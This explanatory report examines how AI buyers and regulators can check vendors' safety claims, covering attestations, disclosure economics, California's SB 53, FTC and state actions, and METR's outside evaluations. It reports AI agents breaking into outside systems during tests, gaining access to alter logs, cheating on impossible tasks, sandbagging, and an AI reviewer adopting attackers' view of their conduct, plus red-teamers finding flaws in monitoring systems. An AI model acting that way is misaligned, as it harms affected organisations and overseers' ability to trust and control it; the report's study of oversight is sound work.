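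They describe the enclave as 21.7 times as expensive as a GPU, but by their own prices that ratio is for the ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Even so, $5.80 is a small price for a short test, and they expect enclaves on suitable GPUs to cut the overhead to about five times.

Compression is a more serious problem for safety claims. The compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model on the GPU scored 58.9%. Some of the gap came from answers that the scoring program could not read. If a developer sold the uncompressed model but used the enclave's score to argue that it lacked a dangerous ability, the conclusion could be wrong even if the attestation were genuine, because the model tested was weaker than the one on sale.

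Customers also have to trust the maker of the secure hardware, which was Amazon in this experiment. Running the test on several makers' hardware reduces that dependence, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the model or the questions.

Both methods prove the result of a test but not the test's quality. South and colleagues write that such an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A developer could prove that its model scored low on a test without having tried hard to get a high score. It could also prove the model's scores on three tests and never mention a fourth. Both papers test a model answering prompts, so an attestation for a product with tools and a scaffold would also need to cover those.

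### Models the developer has not declared

An attestation covers only the model the developer chose to submit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how states could check each other's compliance with AI rules, divides verification into two problems. Inspectors have to confirm that the models, data and test results a developer has declared are genuine. They also have to confirm that there is no undeclared activity, such as an unreported training run in a known data centre or a whole data centre that nobody has disclosed.

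Cryptographic proofs and enclaves help mainly with declared activity. To look for undeclared activity, Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the computing a developer reports with the amount its data centres could have done. Inspectors would estimate that amount from measurements such as power use. Baker and colleagues also suggest interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they depend on someone knowing about a violation and being willing to report it. The hardware methods still need much research before they could work against a determined cheat.

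Buyers can often ignore undeclared models because they care about the product they use, but regulators need to consider them. The models that broke into other organisations in 2026 were running in developers' tests, some of which used versions that no customer could buy. Baker and colleagues also point out that even a fully verified score doesn't show whether a rule based on it reduces the risk.

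### Cheap talk

Most assurances come with no proof, so the buyer has to consider why the vendor would tell the truth. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard analysis of such statements, which economists call cheap talk, in 1982. In their model, one party knows something and can say anything about it without penalty, and the other then makes a decision that affects them both. The closer the two parties' interests are, the more the listener can learn.

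Suppose an assistant's safety is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the buyer wants to give the assistant the same share of the company's data. The vendor knows this number but always wants the buyer to share 0.1 more. If the buyer believed any exact figure the vendor gave, a vendor whose assistant was at 0.6 would say 0.7.

The vendor can still credibly say whether the assistant is above or below 0.3. The buyer then shares a fraction of the data equal to the midpoint of the stated range, which is 0.65 if the assistant is above 0.3 and 0.15 if it is below. A vendor at exactly 0.3 would like the buyer to share 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. Vendors above 0.3 therefore prefer the larger share and those below it prefer the smaller one, so neither group gains by lying. If vendors wanted the buyer to share at least 0.25 more than the right amount, nothing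 they said would be credible, and the buyer should ignore it.

This suggests that a buyer should trust coarse statements more than precise ones it can't check, and should put little trust in either if the vendor wants the sale whatever the risk. Real vendors usually care about the risk to some extent, because a customer's data breach can drive away other customers. The model also assumes that nobody can check the statement later and that lying carries no penalty.

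### What silence reveals

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate papers in 1981 that buyers should take a seller's silence as bad news when sellers can prove what they say. Suppose five vendors know that their products block 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of attacks, respectively. If all of them kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 60%. The vendors at 80% and 100% would then publish their results. The average of the remaining three is 40%, so the vendor at 60% would publish too. That leaves an average of 30%, which gives the vendor at 40% a reason to publish. Only the worst vendor has nothing to gain from publishing, and buyers can work out its result from its silence.

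The argument's first condition is that the seller knows the answer, and AI developers often don't. In May 2026, Anthropic said nothing about a break-in its model had committed in April, because the company didn't yet know about it. Ronald Dye examined this kind of case in 1985. In an example with 100 vendors, half have never run the test, and the other half have results spread evenly over the same five scores. The untested products are just as good on average, and a vendor can't prove it has no result. The vendors that scored 20% and 40% now do better by keeping quiet, because the average for all the silent vendors is about 51%. Of the 70 silent vendors, 20 are hiding a bad result, and buyers can't tell which.

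The argument also assumes that publishing has no downside for developers and that buyers notice when a developer doesn't publish. But developers have some good reasons for secrecy, and Kuehnert and colleagues found that some of the public bodies that buy AI products did not want technical evidence. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety results for 25 of 30 agents, and the most likely explanation is therefore a mixture of bad results, tests that were never run and buyers who never asked.

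A vendor's silence is more informative when the vendor must know the answer and has no good reason to hide it. Any vendor can find out which tools its assistant has, what its account can do, and how many attempts the testers made. If it won't tell a serious customer even in confidence, the customer has some reason to suspect that the answer is unfavorable. Baker and colleagues mention a similar practice in nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors can presume that a state refusing to cooperate is breaking the rules. Cheaper attestations would strengthen this inference, because a developer with a good result could prove it and would have one fewer excuse for silence.

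### Penalties for false statements

A penalty gives a vendor a reason not to lie even when the customer can't check. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, creates such penalties for developers of the largest models. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI policy, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework.

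The law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The law would probably cover a claim that a model could not help someone make a biological weapon, but it would not cover a claim that an office assistant can't forward a contract to a competitor.

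The law exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This protects a developer that tested carefully but was wrong. A developer that never tested might honestly believe its claim, but it would have more trouble showing that the belief was reasonable. The law also lets developers redact their reports, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. Investigators may therefore be able to compare a public claim with the evidence behind it later.

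The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to developers above the revenue threshold, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). Legislators' changes to the bill included the good-faith exemption and a cut in the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. For a company with revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. If a false statement had a one-in-ten chance of bringing the full penalty, the expected cost would be $100,000, which a single large contract could easily outweigh. The state's Attorney General enforces the penalty, according to a copy of the bill from the law firm Sidley, so a misled customer can't simply collect it.

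A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that the rule gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. That may well happen in interviews and blog posts. Avoiding the subject is harder in formal reports, because the same law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model.

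More ordinary claims come under consumer-protection and securities law. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Workado of claiming without evidence that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. Independent testing had found it 53% accurate on general text. The FTC said that Workado had built the tool for academic writing but promoted it for much wider use. Workado settled, and the FTC made the order final that August. The company paid no fine but had to notify customers and stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence.

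A year earlier, the US Securities and Exchange Commission had found that an investment adviser, Delphia, falsely claimed to use AI and its clients' data to choose investments. Delphia agreed to pay $225,000. The evidence in Workado's case included someone else's test of the product, but Delphia's claim was about its own operations, which a regulator can examine. A customer of either company would have struggled to prove the same thing alone.

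The FTC opened an inquiry into the largest AI developers in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, and confirmed it on 30 September. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) says the inquiry concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. In October the agency sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency asked for marketing materials as well as documents about incidents and safeguards. Investigators could therefore compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew.

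On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives in an investigation. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación* (2026) reports that the agency had taken no formal action against either company by 4 November. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said the logs showed that the systems were following instructions and not acting on their own. If the FTC keeps to that view, a developer may find it hard to avoid responsibility by blaming a rogue model.

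California went further on 16 November and sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. No customer could have checked these assurances about affordances and oversight. The complaint's caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the disputed practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed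 technical and independent reports.

The court has not ruled on any of this. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. California also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If this is true, even an investigator with legal powers can struggle to see the evidence behind an assurance, and a customer who sends a questionnaire is far less likely to see it.

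A buyer can still make the law more useful by putting a precise claim in the contract, such as "the assistant's host connects only to these two addresses". A vendor may refuse only because its lawyers are cautious, but the buyer should find out the reason before connecting the assistant to anything valuable.

### Matching the check to the claim

The table assumes that the buyer has ordinary access to the product and no independent evaluation of it.

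| Kind of claim | What the buyer can do alone | What can add support | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: "it solves these tasks" | Try the product on a sample of its own work | Proof of the published score; penalties for exaggerated claims | Performance on work unlike the sample or the test |
| Inability: "it cannot carry out a cyberattack" | Look for one success, which would disprove the claim | Proof that the developer ran the stated test; SB 53, if the claim concerns catastrophic risk | Whether better elicitation would succeed |
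| Propensity: "it will not reveal confidential files" | Run trials in a copy of its own systems and read the logs of real use | Proof of the developer's test results; a precise contract term | Rare behaviour, and behaviour in situations nobody tried |
| Affordance: "it has no internet access" | Restrict the permission and test the connection | For the vendor's machines, an attestation of the software they run | Unknown flaws, and misuse of permitted connections |
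| Agency: "it acts only on instructions" | Remove automatic triggers, enforce approvals in its own systems and read the log of each step | The vendor's answer about what happens when nobody approves a request | Unrequested steps within the remaining permissions |

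## What outside evaluation adds, and where it too depends on the developer

A company that buys an AI assistant can restrict its permissions and read its logs, but it usually can't switch off the model's safety filters to see what the model could do without them. An outside evaluator sometimes can, if the developer agrees. Because the evaluator needs that agreement, the developer has some influence over what the evaluator sees, how long the work lasts and what the public learns.

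### What an outsider brings

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, says outside assessments can help confirm a safety claim, add independent methods and supply expertise. Independent methods matter most for a claim that a model can't do something, because a new test may find an ability that the developer's test missed.

Outside experts can quickly find weaknesses that a developer doesn't know about. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. Both developers employ skilled security engineers, who had presumably already looked for such weaknesses.

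Outside evaluators also have less reason to hurry. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on developers' safety teams to narrow a test or approve a model early so it can launch on time. They note that tests by the British and American government institutes have found problems that developers then fixed before release. An evaluator who works with several companies can also compare them and pass on good practice.

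Preparing for an outside evaluation can itself help, as when Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for METR. But outside evaluators face the same scientific limits as the developer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to be sure test results mean much outside the settings that produced them.

### What the outsider still takes on trust

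An evaluator who tests a model over the internet can't see which model is answering, because it runs on machines the developer controls. It may be an earlier version of the product or have different filters. Brundage and colleagues suggest building a statistical signature from the model's answers and comparing it with answers from the version on sale. Short engagements rarely leave time for this.

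Evaluators also need complete records. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI supplied all the data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that the first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for known signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to miss anything the searcher doesn't already know about. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts chosen more simply, by looking for any use of the agents' main message board.

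METR could then check for itself how complete the collection was. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The check couldn't show whether the board's own records were intact. Agents had gained enough access to alter those records by the time OpenAI copied them on 20 July. METR thought such tampering unlikely but could not rule it out.

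An evaluator may learn only afterwards whether it was given enough time. OpenAI first planned for METR to spend two days on its premises, then invited it back twice, for six days in all. METR at first thought that "PHASEONE", a term common in the agents' messages, meant a stage in one of their projects, but on the third visit it learned that this was an agent's name.

Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so nobody could read them all in six days. METR gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol made mistakes that METR took some time to notice, and it often accepted the attacking agents' view of their own behaviour. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if Sol had lied.

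### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade audits by how much the auditor still has to assume. The readiness estimates in the table date from January 2026.

| Level | Time | Main access | What the auditor still accepts or assumes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company says about itself | Achievable |
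| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; computing records; full safety cases; staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and detailed logs; authority to examine anything | That monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
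| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and short-notice visits | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An auditor at the first level might report that in three weeks it found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is useful, but the auditor could easily miss an ability that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal, and it would miss any deliberate concealment.

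At the second level, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, removes all safeguards and checks that the model under test is the one on sale. It also looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. An audit like this can reveal that a company published only its best results or ignored its own rules for releasing a model. It could still miss a secret training run, or a problem in a department the auditor did not sample.

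The third level is not yet feasible, partly because auditors would have to rule out undeclared training runs by accounting for all of the company's computing, which Brundage and colleagues call technically difficult. Auditors would also need logs with cryptographic proof of origin, and automatic systems to detect when a model's behaviour changes. The company would have to open every process to outsiders for years, someone else would have to pay for the audit, and an oversight body would have to be able to inspect it.

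The fourth level assumes that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Auditors would have to take apart samples of its computer chips to look for tampering, and several unconnected teams would have to reach their conclusions separately. Brundage and colleagues compare this with checking compliance with an arms-control treaty, and expect governments to be involved. Some of the tools exist only as prototypes. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried running evaluations in secure enclaves, but only on small systems outside normal use.

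They roughly estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year above that. These sums are small for a leading developer but too high for many buyers, which is a good reason to share one audit among thousands of customers.

Brundage and colleagues limit their scheme to companies that develop the most advanced models. It leaves out companies that only build products on those models, so buyers would still have to check the product itself.

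### METR's terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two METR investigations show how much terms can vary. METR's agreement with OpenAI covered the Hugging Face attack. Its agreement with Anthropic, which the company announced in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers the four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems.

| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
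|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days on the premises, over three visits | Eight weeks, with an option to extend by mutual agreement |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July | The four incidents |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, which OpenAI selected | Wide-ranging access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents |
| Staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers | Access to employees, who may share confidential information |

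METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used roughly $400,000 of free credit for running OpenAI's models. That is as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-1 audit to cost. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR states that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and tokens.

METR and OpenAI agreed to leave several subjects out of METR's review, including how well the safeguards worked, how badly security was damaged, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. METR also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. It could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had also made inaccessible to its own researchers.

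OpenAI asked for the seventh question, on whether the test exercise had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was sensible, and METR found that impossible tasks had pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. But METR examined the exercise and not the safeguards, so readers can learn more about the exercise from its report. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm it, so readers can't treat METR's findings as an endorsement of OpenAI's account.

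The terms with Anthropic are clearly better on time and access, but their value depends on what METR can publish. Eight weeks from the announcement would have ended on 4 November, though the work may have started later or continued for longer. METR did publish a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but it concerned the use of AI to speed up research. It is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

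On 23 November, METR's page of updates listed no report on the Claude incidents. That is weak evidence that none had appeared, because the page also omitted METR's August report on Hugging Face.

### Redactions and vetoes

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the broad scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. METR's private report included more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. METR paraphrased others and marked them as such. It stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. This is reassuring, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

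Anthropic had even more control over a review that METR published on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions. But the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check the underlying facts.

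METR's report of 5 November had the opposite problem. METR spent 11 weeks on it and had access to interviews and sensitive internal data, but Anthropic removed a lot from the public version. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's statement that these redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk.

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up too. That reason is plausible, but it would be hard to test without seeing the details.

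Developers also have reason to worry about what evaluators might leak. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

An evaluator may also censor itself. METR admits that it was "consciously aware" during the OpenAI investigation that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. This affected its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, although METR stands by its conclusions. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in an earlier project with several companies it set a high bar for disputing redactions and offered participants a "silent exit option". It sometimes held back unflattering claims.

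METR deserves credit for saying so, but the admission should affect how people read its reports. If companies can withdraw quietly, those with the worst results have the most reason to do it, and the companies that remain will make the industry look safer than it is. A criticism that survives this process is probably well founded, but readers can conclude less from the absence of criticism.

### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

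A developer may do nothing even after an evaluator finds a serious problem and publishes it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of what happens after publication. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026 and containing 1,120 separate findings.

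Most of these did not identify a problem that anyone could follow up. The researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about a particular model or developer that could point to a credible safety hazard, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response from the company on the public record.

To count as specific, a response had to be a mitigation such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and link it explicitly to the finding. A company could therefore have fixed a problem and still be among the 154. It might have:

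- made the repair without crediting the evaluator
- kept the repair secret because a description would help attackers
- already been working on the same problem
- replaced the model with a newer one that did not have the fault

The 86% figure thus measures missing public evidence, and the share of findings that companies ignored could be much lower. If they quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have responded to 102 of the 179, or 57%, instead of the 25 that the study could confirm. Nobody outside the companies knows the true figure. Some of the 25 documented repairs may also have failed.

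Governments did little more in public. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings and checking repairs, like those in finance, transport and drug regulation. Casper had already argued for closer scrutiny before this study appeared, when he co-wrote a proposal for AI audits with Brundage and many others, but the study's definitions are clear enough for a sceptic to count the cases again.

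A buyer can do something similar on a small scale. If an evaluator has published a serious finding about the model behind a product, the buyer can ask the vendor what changed and who checked the fix. A vendor that builds on another company's model may not know, but it can pass the question on to that company.

### Who pays the evaluators

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* identified who conducted and funded the 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. It classes 68% of them as internal. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, and in some cases the developers they help to evaluate also fund them. Much of the money comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study could count only disclosed funding.

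An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. METR avoids this by refusing payment, and in August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it can't examine a company's internal records without permission, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

An evaluator's donors can also raise doubts. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties could make an evaluator too ready to see danger, though it could also be too lenient because it depends on the company for access. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. Readers can judge an evaluator's conclusions better if it publishes its methods and as many transcripts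 as it safely can.

Brundage and colleagues propose disclosing financial ties and requiring a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also propose standard contracts, so that companies can't choose auditors for their easy terms. An audit at the third level would need funding from someone other than the company being audited. These measures would make auditors less financially dependent on developers, but auditors would also need a secure right of access.

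### What is required and what is only promised

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to use any. A developer could comply by stating that no outsider was involved, and buyers would at least know that.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. A company is exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires developers of such models to evaluate them.

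In the United States, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document in late September 2026. NPR reports that it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices. The pledge is voluntary. A company that advertised an outside audit it never had might face a consumer-protection case, but a company could probably keep this pledge with a short review on terms it wrote itself.

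On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received company equipment, office space and access to internal systems broadly like that of its own risk assessors. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can still redact certain material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built, but this is much better than a veto over publication.

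Security specialists disagreed about how much six people could do. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as rare and hoped it would become standard. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the team to bank examiners, and Krell replied that large banks have whole teams of them, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents.

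Krell is probably right that six people can't review everything, but they don't need to. They can choose which records to sample, and staff who don't know what the team will read next have a reason to keep all the records in order. Another weakness of the comparison with banks is that bank examiners have legal authority to inspect a bank, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

Access also has to give outsiders something they can use, a concern that Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises about the new commitments. A buyer who sees "independently evaluated" in a vendor's brochure has reason to ask for the report. If it leaves out which version the evaluator tested, how long the work took, who chose the methods and who could remove findings, the buyer can't tell whether the evaluation deserves more trust than the developer's own tests.
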